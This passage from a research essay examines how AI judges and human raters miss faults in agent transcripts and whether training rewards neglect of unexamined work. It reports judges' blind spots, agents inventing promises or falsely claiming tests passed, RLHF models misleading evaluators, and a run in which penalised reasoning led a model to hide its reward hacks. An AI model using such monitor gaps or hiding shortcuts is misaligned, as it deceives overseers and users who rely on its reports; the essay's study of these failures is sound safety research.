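| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Issued a refund without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
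| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge had to score zero on paired discrimination for these four faults because they leave the reply word for word the same as in the parent run. Its recall on them depended on how often it flagged correct replies of the same kind. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the order was too old, was non-refundable or belonged to someone else. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

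Sorting faults by their consequences doesn't fix the problem. Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the right refund or escalation, and loud if it doesn't. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but these rates overstate how well it could detect wrong outcomes. Its paired discrimination was only 0.39 for loud faults and 0.05 for silent ones, all of it from the two faults that change the reply. For example, a refund of the wrong amount is a loud fault, but a judge can't detect it from a reply that quotes the right amount.

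High recall can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, more than any other judge in the test, but it also flagged every clean run.

### Catching the step but not the promise

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If only 5% of runs were faulty, that rate would make about 40% of the judge's flags wrong.

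The same judge flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of the nine were the same sentence, which offered a €10 voucher as an apology, and the judge caught it every time. It flagged the other three invented sentences in only one of the 42 runs that contained them. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the transcript mentions no subscription. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

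The judge mentions the reply in its written reasoning in at least 39 of the 41 cases it missed, and in 11 it mentions the invented content and accepts it. Of the four stages between an error and a verdict, the judge seems to have failed at recognising the error rather than at looking. But a model's stated reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its verdict, so this is weaker evidence than a recording of a person's gaze would be.

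To test whether instructions matter when the judge has every step, Mohammadi gave the model the full transcripts but this time asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. It flagged all 100 runs with an improper refund, but only 32 of the 50 lookups for an invented product and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent hadn't read the policy. A judge with the whole transcript can therefore pass a run despite a fault that the same model would flag under different instructions. The model may have detected more faults than it reported, since it was told to judge the reply.

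These runs are much simpler than most agent transcripts. Each one, including the judge's instructions, takes up about 1,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the average run in *SearchAuditor*. The planted faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, 13 runs went wrong, all because the agent stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught nearly all the planted early stops, which ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution.

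### Do judges do worse on longer runs?

Most judges do worse on longer runs, but it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from length itself. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 language models were then scored on how often their labels matched. On the longest quarter of runs in each of four sets of tasks, the models' accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points. Their first-error accuracy, which requires picking the same first wrong step as people did or agreeing that there is none, fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

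First-error accuracy would fall with length even if a judge examined every step equally well. Suppose a judge labels each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. To identify a first error at step k, it has to label the first k steps correctly, and the probability of that is 0.95^k. That is 81% for an error at step 4 and 54% for one at step 12. This compounding doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on individual steps.

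The mix of right and wrong steps might explain some of that drop. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four sets, and naturally contained more wrong steps. The two judges whose mistakes Fan and colleagues examined tended to label steps as helpful too often, which would lead to more errors in runs with many wrong steps. But Fan and colleagues also found, when they analyzed individual mistakes, that models overlooked factual errors and policy violations, especially small ones buried in long text.

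The runs averaged between 3 and 16 steps, depending on the set and on whether they succeeded, so "long" is relative here. *DeFA* (2026) tested ways of locating the step that caused a failure in longer runs. The best method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), however, used a small model and found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy in one of its two datasets. The other dataset, assembled by hand, included very long runs in which the exact step was hard to find.

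AI judges may miss errors in long transcripts partly because the effects can appear long after the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A longer run can put more steps between the two.

Judges can also reject long runs that succeeded. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three judges of web-browsing agents, including GPT-4o, accepted 84 to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third. The paper warns that length alone may not explain the drop. Long runs may, for instance, involve harder tasks or contain detours that look like failure.

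### Errors that span several turns

A judge may also notice an error without changing its verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in conversations with five to nine customer turns. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated quality check caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

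Zhang and colleagues rate the judge as moderately good at catching problems visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, and poor at catching problems that span several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer didn't ask for. These ratings cover seven example problems and are not measured detection rates.

The catch rate was low mostly because the company's check ignored the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 problems under tone of voice. None of them caused a conversation to fail.

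Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often saw these problems, but its notes don't establish this. The judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, whereas two people who separately labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. The sample may have contained a different mix of conversations, but many of the notes could be false alarms. A judge that often suspects a cart problem will often be right even without detecting one, just as Mohammadi's reply-only judge "caught" faults it couldn't see. Running the judge on corrected versions of the same conversations would show how many of the problems it had detected.

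### Judges that choose what to open

Lù and colleagues used a paired design on much longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Swapping the instructions between the two recordings turns a pair of successes into a pair of failures that look just as competent. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the logo as requested.

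A judge can't pass this test by recognising finished work. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions from the judge Qwen 3.6 27B, it accepted about 99% of the recordings, whether or not they matched the instructions.

Most judges received the runs in two ways. In the direct version, the judge got every action and a shrunken copy of every screenshot in one request. In the other, the judge used tools to open the action log and whichever screenshots it selected. The table covers the harder part of the benchmark, 528 recordings that three other models often misjudged, and counts unusable answers as errors.

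| Judge | How it read the run | Failures rejected | Successes wrongly rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 90.0% | 28.2% | 61.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 80.7% | 43.6% | 37.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 89.7% | 34.4% | 55.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 84.7% | 30.0% | 54.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 75.4% | 23.3% | 52.1 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 65.4% | 24.7% | 40.7 points |
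| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 61.5% | 6.2% | 55.3 points |

The last column is similar to paired discrimination, except that some failures no longer have a matching success because the researchers removed doubtful ones. Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made little difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen. The tools came with different software around each model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what to look at.

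The tool-using judges left a record of which screenshots they opened, so their coverage is easy to measure. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 opened 8 screenshots per run, GPT-5.5 opened 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30. That is between 6% and 25% of the screenshots in the median run, which had 121 steps. Opening more screenshots did not reliably lead to better verdicts, since Gemini opened nearly four times as many as Claude and did only slightly better. Which screenshots a judge opens may matter more than how many, as with the radiologists who searched a quarter of the lung tissue.

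A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 49%. It reached 58% when given the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots.

The judges seemed especially weak on side effects, where the run achieves its goal but also does something harmful that nobody asked for. In one recording, the agent posted a project update to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction hadn't called for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. GPT-5.5 had the best score on side effects across the whole benchmark, but it was only 24%. To score, a judge must both reject the run and label the failure as a side effect. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301 failures, 107 of which were side effects. Even if all 30 were side effects, it must have rejected at least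 77 of the 107, or 72%, so it often rejected the run but put the failure in a different category.

Length had little to do with which recordings were hard to judge. The median length was 122 steps in the harder part of the benchmark and 118 in the easier part, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a balanced accuracy above 92%. Small differences between what the instruction asked for and what the recording shows may cause more difficulty than length, at least among runs that are all fairly long.

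### Do newer models miss less?

When newer models are used as judges, they accept fewer failed runs but often reject more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues tested this on 106 web-browsing runs that outside annotators had labelled. With GPT-4o, WebVoyager's judge accepted 60% of the failed runs and rejected 12% of the successful ones. With GPT-5.2, it accepted 28% and rejected 18%. On their own set of 140 runs, the same upgrade cut the share of failed runs accepted from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successful runs rejected from 24% to 44%. On that set, WebJudge also agreed with people less when it used GPT-5.2 than when it used the older o4-mini.

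Rosset and colleagues then built their own judge, also on GPT-5.2. It writes a list of criteria for the task, scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones. On the 106 runs, it accepted only 8% of the failures but rejected 31% of the successes. The researchers credit its handling of screenshots, but they also estimate that better criteria produced about half of the improvement during development, so screenshot handling can't be the whole explanation.

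Judges seem to handle long transcripts better when they reason before answering. In *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini 3 Flash was relatively stable on the longest runs when it reasoned first, but lost considerable accuracy when it didn't. Larger and more capable models were also generally more stable. The newest judges in any of these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026, and current models may do better.

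### How AI misses compare with human ones

People miss errors that AI judges catch. Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their AI judge's verdict and reasoning after the annotators had reached their own verdicts. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had overlooked. The two people who labelled Zhang's 80 conversations disagreed on eight, and in seven of these, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

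A second reading may help people more than it helps an AI judge. In the letter-search experiment by Li and colleagues, people's misses were almost entirely random, so a second look would catch most of them. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each transcript, with some randomness in its answers, and took a majority vote. This brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those, no run flagged anything. Rerunning the same judge mostly repeats its mistakes, though a different model or instruction might catch what it misses.

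People and AI judges share some weaknesses. People often accept a wrong answer because the agent's process seems reasonable, and Mohammadi's judge accepted false promises after confirming that the agent had followed the procedure. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's narration can also change AI judges' verdicts when its actions stay the same.

People and AI judges can miss the same error even when they start from opposite ends of a run. Many people look at the final result and open the transcript only if something seems wrong, while Mohammadi's judge went through the transcript and seldom checked the agent's reply against it. In the shop owner's case, a judge that checks each step might well flag the edit that disabled the failing test. But suppose the agent had left the tests alone, never run them, and still reported that they all passed. No step would look wrong, and the judge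 could catch the false report only by checking whether the transcript contained a test run.

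## Why would training favour agents that neglect what is not examined?

Training favours neglect when skipping a piece of work earns a higher average reward than doing it. If evaluators rarely examine that work, skipping it is rarely penalised, but something else has to make skipping it raise the average reward.

Take an invented example in which the shop owner's approval is the reward, worth 1 if the owner accepts the run and 0 otherwise. An agent that does all the work earns approval 70% of the time, because its checks sometimes turn up problems that it then has to report. An agent that skips a check and reports it as done earns approval 85% of the time if the owner doesn't notice, and never if the owner does. With a detection rate of q, skipping pays when

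0.85 × (1 − q) > 0.70,

so when q is below about 0.18. If the owner notices one false report in ten, skipping earns 0.765 on average and beats full work. If the owner notices one in four, it earns 0.64 and loses.

The threshold is 1 − a/b, where a is the approval rate for full work and b is the rate for an unnoticed false report, so it rises as the false report looks better relative to full work. Lowering b from 85% to 75% cuts the threshold to 7%, and if b equals a, any chance of detection makes skipping the worse option. With b at 85%, the threshold is 8% if the agent loses a full point for a noticed false report instead of earning nothing. If there is no penalty and the owner approves one in five runs despite noticing the problem, the threshold rises to 23%.

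A single evaluator can discourage some kinds of neglect but not others. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged every run in which the agent failed to look up the refund policy, but only 18% of the invented promises. With the payoffs above, training on its verdicts would eliminate the missing lookups, but false promises would still about break even.

### What has to be true for this to happen

Training favours selective neglect only if the gap in evaluators' attention is stable. Suppose evaluators catch a skipped check 60% of the time in one segment and 5% in another, and skipping raises the agent's expected reward only in the second. If they switched their attention between the two at random, they would catch 32.5% of skipped checks in each on average, and skipping would raise expected reward in neither. Evaluators' habits, such as never opening test output, therefore matter more than their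 occasional lapses.

The agent's behaviour also has to vary from run to run. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward function only ever evaluates what the model tries. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of skipping by

e^(η × (average reward for skipping − average reward for full work)),

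where η is the step size. With η = 1 and a detection rate of 10%, an agent that skips the check in 1% of runs will skip it in half of them after about 71 updates. An agent that never skips it will never start.

Finally, the reward has to depend on the evaluator's verdict. Developers also train models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example runs and receives no score. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, attribute many safety-relevant properties to this kind of training. The argument about reward doesn't apply directly there, but it applies indirectly if developers keep only the examples an evaluator approved, since those will include any false reports the evaluator missed. Even catching the bad examples may not be enough, because Engels and Nanda found that filtering out runs with an undesirable trait often failed to remove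 the trait from the model.

None of these conditions concerns what the agent wants. An agent that loses track of a check and an agent that plans to skip it get the same reward for the same report, and training makes both behaviours more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to separate reasoning about reward from behaviour that earns high reward without such reasoning, and finds that more diverse training favours the reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, likewise proposes that training on outcomes pushes models towards tracking their grader, because this earns high reward under almost any reward function. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce that paper's effect in the open model Olmo 3 and could not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a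 way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

If the evaluator changes, an agent that skips a check out of habit would probably keep skipping it, while one that reasons about its grader could switch to skipping whatever the new evaluator doesn't examine.

### Neglect as a matter of degree

An agent can also do a check badly instead of skipping it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

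If an aspect has true importance w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its importance were λr + (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's goals, which the agent may have partly absorbed. If the evaluation leaves an aspect out, r is 0 and this falls to (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang claim only that the agent behaves as if it calculated this.

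Suppose two aspects are equally important (w = 1), the evaluation examines only one of them (r = 1), λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then gives the examined aspect a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5, so it spends 20% of its effort on the unexamined aspect when 50% would be best. Compared with an even split, total quality is only 5% lower, but the quality of the unexamined aspect is 37% lower.

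Wang and Huang go too far in concluding that such distortion is inevitable under any finite evaluation. Their proof assumes that some aspects have no effect on the score, but a single overall score that weighed every aspect correctly would cause no distortion. Segments that nobody reads do fit the assumption, unless their quality shows up somewhere else. Wang and Huang accept that the effect weakens when the same effort improves both examined and unexamined aspects.

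Another argument is that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. But this count treats every pair as equally important, and many may hardly affect the result.

### What RLHF learns from a rater who sees part of the run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when a rater judges runs from incomplete observations and the training process assumes that the rater saw everything. Each run is a sequence of states, s, with a true value G(s). The rater sees only the observations O(s) and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns a probability to each run s′ that could have produced them. To the rater, the run is worth the average value of those possibilities:

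G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

The rater compares runs according to G_obs, with the same formula for noisy choices that standard reward models use. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training then looks for the policy π, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, that maximises

J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over the runs that π produces.

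The developer wanted to maximise J(π), the average of the true value G(s).

The rater overestimates a run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's runs and define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimate is higher, and so is J_obs.
- Overjustification: the average underestimate is lower, and so is J. The agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but at a cost that isn't worth paying.

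Both can occur in one of their examples, where an agent has installed the programming language Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. Compared with stopping, a successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −1. Attempts succeed half the time. By default, the log shows only failures. The agent can choose a long log that also confirms success, but the user dislikes it, so a successful installation is then worth one point less (an illustrative figure). When the log doesn't show NumPy, the rater can't tell whether the agent installed it or never tried. The rater's trust is the probability they give to a successful installation in that case.

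| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | Value to a rater with 90% trust | Value to a rater with 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries, with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the trusting rater, training produces an agent that doesn't try. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the agent's work by 4.5 points. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater no longer underestimates anything. With the sceptical rater, training produces an agent that installs NumPy and keeps the long log, which is only overjustification and loses half a point.

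At these payoffs, no level of trust leads the agent to the best behaviour, which is to try and keep the default log. An agent that doesn't try leaves the same log as one that succeeds quietly, and it never risks a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both.

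The theorem therefore classifies failures but does not predict how common they are. There are no failures to classify if every policy that looks best to the rater is also truly best.

### Where inattention fits, and where it does not

Lang and colleagues mostly consider information that raters can't see, such as the web pages a chatbot has read. A segment that the rater could open but doesn't has the same effect on the verdict. If an owner reads only the final report, the report is the observation, and the belief is what the owner assumes about the tests.

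Attention is partly random, however, so one rater may notice a failed test that another misses in the same transcript. Lang and colleagues note that their derivation doesn't work for random observations. Suppose a faulty run looks 1 point better than its rival when the rater misses the fault, and 10 points worse when the rater sees it, which happens 20% of the time. On average it looks 1.2 points worse, so it would score lower on J_obs. But the rater prefers it 73% of the time after missing the fault and almost never after seeing it, so it wins 58% of comparisons overall. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the faulty run 0.34 points higher than its rival. Comparisons record which run lost but not by how much, so random attention can favour neglect even where J_obs would not.

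The model also assumes that what the rater sees depends on the environment's state and not directly on what the agent says. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. The excluded cases include an agent's final report, which can also influence which segments the owner opens next.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more suitable set-up, in which a person's observations can depend on both the assistant's actions and the person's own. It could represent both a report that the agent writes and an evaluator's decision to open the test output. But the assistant and the person in an assistance game share a goal, so the theorem about training on ratings doesn't automatically apply.

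Evaluators can also hold false beliefs about segments they have read. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an evaluator's belief as a list of features, such as whether a proof is correct, and let it differ from the truth even when the whole run is visible. Their version therefore covers the owner who reads "1 skipped" without understanding it.

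### Can evaluators correct for what they did not see?

An evaluator who knows they have skipped something can lower their estimate to allow for it. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. In the NumPy example, such an evaluator would value a log with no mention of NumPy at 5 points if the agent always tries, and at 0 if it never does.

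Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The agent's behaviour changes during training, so the rater's beliefs would have to change with it. A rater who relies on the agent's average record will also equally mark down all logs that don't show whether the agent did the work, so this adjustment can't favour the runs in which it did.

Discounting does favour runs that show their evidence. In the table, the sceptical rater gets an agent worth 1.5 points, while the trusting rater gets one worth nothing. Half a point is a small loss in exchange for that, provided the rater reads enough of the long log to confirm that it contains evidence.

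The rater may need to be extremely sceptical. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can choose whether a failed installation shows up in the log. Suppose a failure loses 5 points and hiding it does 1 more point of harm. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater has to put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or 83%, before training stops favouring the agent that hides failures.

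Developers could instead leave the ratings as they are and model the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Even developers who knew the rater's beliefs perfectly may not be able to infer the rater's values, because different sets of values can produce the same ratings.

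Lang and Forré show when this ambiguity disappears. Suppose the owner values a correct fix at 6 points and a disabled test at −5, but never believes that a test has been disabled. We can then infer the 6 from the owner's ratings, but not the −5. If the owner recognised the disabled test in one run and rated the work at 1 point, we could infer the −5 too. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the material span the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people care about, and they propose using AI models to approximate it.

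### Tests, AI judges and honest habits

Many rewards come from automated tests. Unlike human raters, whose attention can lapse, a test will usually catch a fault it covers every time, but it will never catch one it doesn't cover. Wang and Huang's argument therefore applies to tests as much as to human raters. The shop owner's agent would have lost a reward that required the original tests to pass, but not one that required only that no tests failed.

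AI judges can examine far more of a run than people do. Their misses may also be more consistent, since Mohammadi's judge mostly repeated its mistakes when rerun on the same transcripts. Consistent misses would leave a more stable gap in what judges catch, which is closer to the deterministic observations in the theorem by Lang and colleagues.

One objection is that agents may carry honest habits from work that evaluators check to work they don't. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that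 their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Neither result shows what happens when the same training also rewards neglect where evaluators rarely check.

In economic theory, effort on one task can make effort on another easier or harder, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. An agent that has to show the owner its test results must run the tests, which makes it easier to find faults that the owner would never look for. But polishing the final report uses time that the agent could have spent on those tests.

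Carry-over also depends on whether the agent treats examined and unexamined work alike. Suppose half of its runs involve the check whose omission evaluators catch 60% of the time, and half involve the one whose omission they catch 5% of the time. If the agent treats both checks alike, it earns 0.57 by skipping them, because it is caught 32.5% of the time on average, and 0.70 by doing them. But an agent that skips only the rarely examined check earns 0.75. If some runs happen to follow that pattern, further training will make it more common.

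## Has training made models look better to evaluators than they are?

In the first experiment to test this directly, people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF, even though it had not become more accurate. Flaws in the training set-up probably inflated the effect, and a later re-examination did not repeat the test with human evaluators. Most newer evidence concerns how models react to whatever grades them.

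There is good evidence that some models respond to what is graded, some evidence that training can make models mislead people more often, and very little evidence that models have learned where evaluators don't look. If evaluators approve more bad work after training, the model may just have adapted to what its grader (the person or program that scores its output) rewards. It is a stronger claim that the model has learned where evaluators don't look, because it would have to treat the parts they examine differently from the parts they skip.

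### More approvals, same accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version produced them. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

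For the passage task, the researchers used two reward models in separate training runs. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' votes on chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

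| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

A false approval is a wrong output that the evaluator judged correct. Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the comparison is fair. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which their summary writes as percentages. In relative terms, wrong outputs became about 60% more likely to be approved in both cases.

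Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. They used the full three minutes on the passages with either model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result comes from only ten people, though. Nine of them made more mistakes with the trained model, and the p-value was 0.049.

Three minutes was also far too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reading one takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so an evaluator could read at most a fifth of it, and less after reading the argument. This part of the experiment resembles judging a transcript from its final report, with time for only a few spot checks.

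After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Before training, a wrong argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first. They could also pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

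False approvals can rise even if a model doesn't get worse and has no information about evaluators. Suppose 100 programs are all wrong, and 30 of them pass the simple tests that people write. Training then improves another 20 slightly by fixing their simple failures, but leaves their deeper errors in place. People now approve 50 programs, although all 100 are still wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. This supports their view that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

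### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found two problems with the passage task that the paper does not mention. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86 to 89% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

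A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. The models they trained answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

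This is strong evidence that the original set-up was a poor model of competent RLHF. But it doesn't establish how much of the original effect came from the missing text. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) entirely to the missing text. Yet when they cut the text again in a further run, keeping the newer model and prompts, the reward hacking was still absent. They also count it as reward hacking only if reward rises while accuracy falls. This excludes a model whose arguments grow more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, though such a model would look better than it is.

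They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers were more convincing than before. Even if they were, people might accept fewer wrong answers in total. Suppose people approve 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as in the original experiment, while accuracy improves from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that people approve would then fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers. An owner who accepts whatever looks right would be slightly better off with the trained model, but would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

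In the forum version of the critique, Wen's team reply that they used the flawed reward models deliberately. They argue that people with little time can't check long articles either, and that training software outside the richest laboratories commonly cuts off inputs. They add that they never rewarded or prompted deception, and that whether a set-up counts as intentional is a matter of degree.

On the question of inattention, their reply is partly convincing. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator who reads the report and never opens the evidence. But the model in training mostly couldn't see the passage either, so it wasn't neglecting work it could have done. A better test would give the full passage to the model in training and withhold it from the reward model. If the model then stopped using the passage, that would be a direct example of training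 that favours neglect. Chandna and colleagues changed what both models could see, so their results don't cover this case.

The programming result is more credible. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model's 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. They also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback.

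None of this was tested on long agent runs. The outputs were single arguments and short programs, from models that were small even by 2024 standards.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

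During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in the use of hacking terms, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the 26% reflects a rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. The rest of the drop in hacking terms would have to come from the model writing less about each hack or using other words for it.

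In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the frequency of hacking terms stayed about the same throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion of hacking. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking itself.

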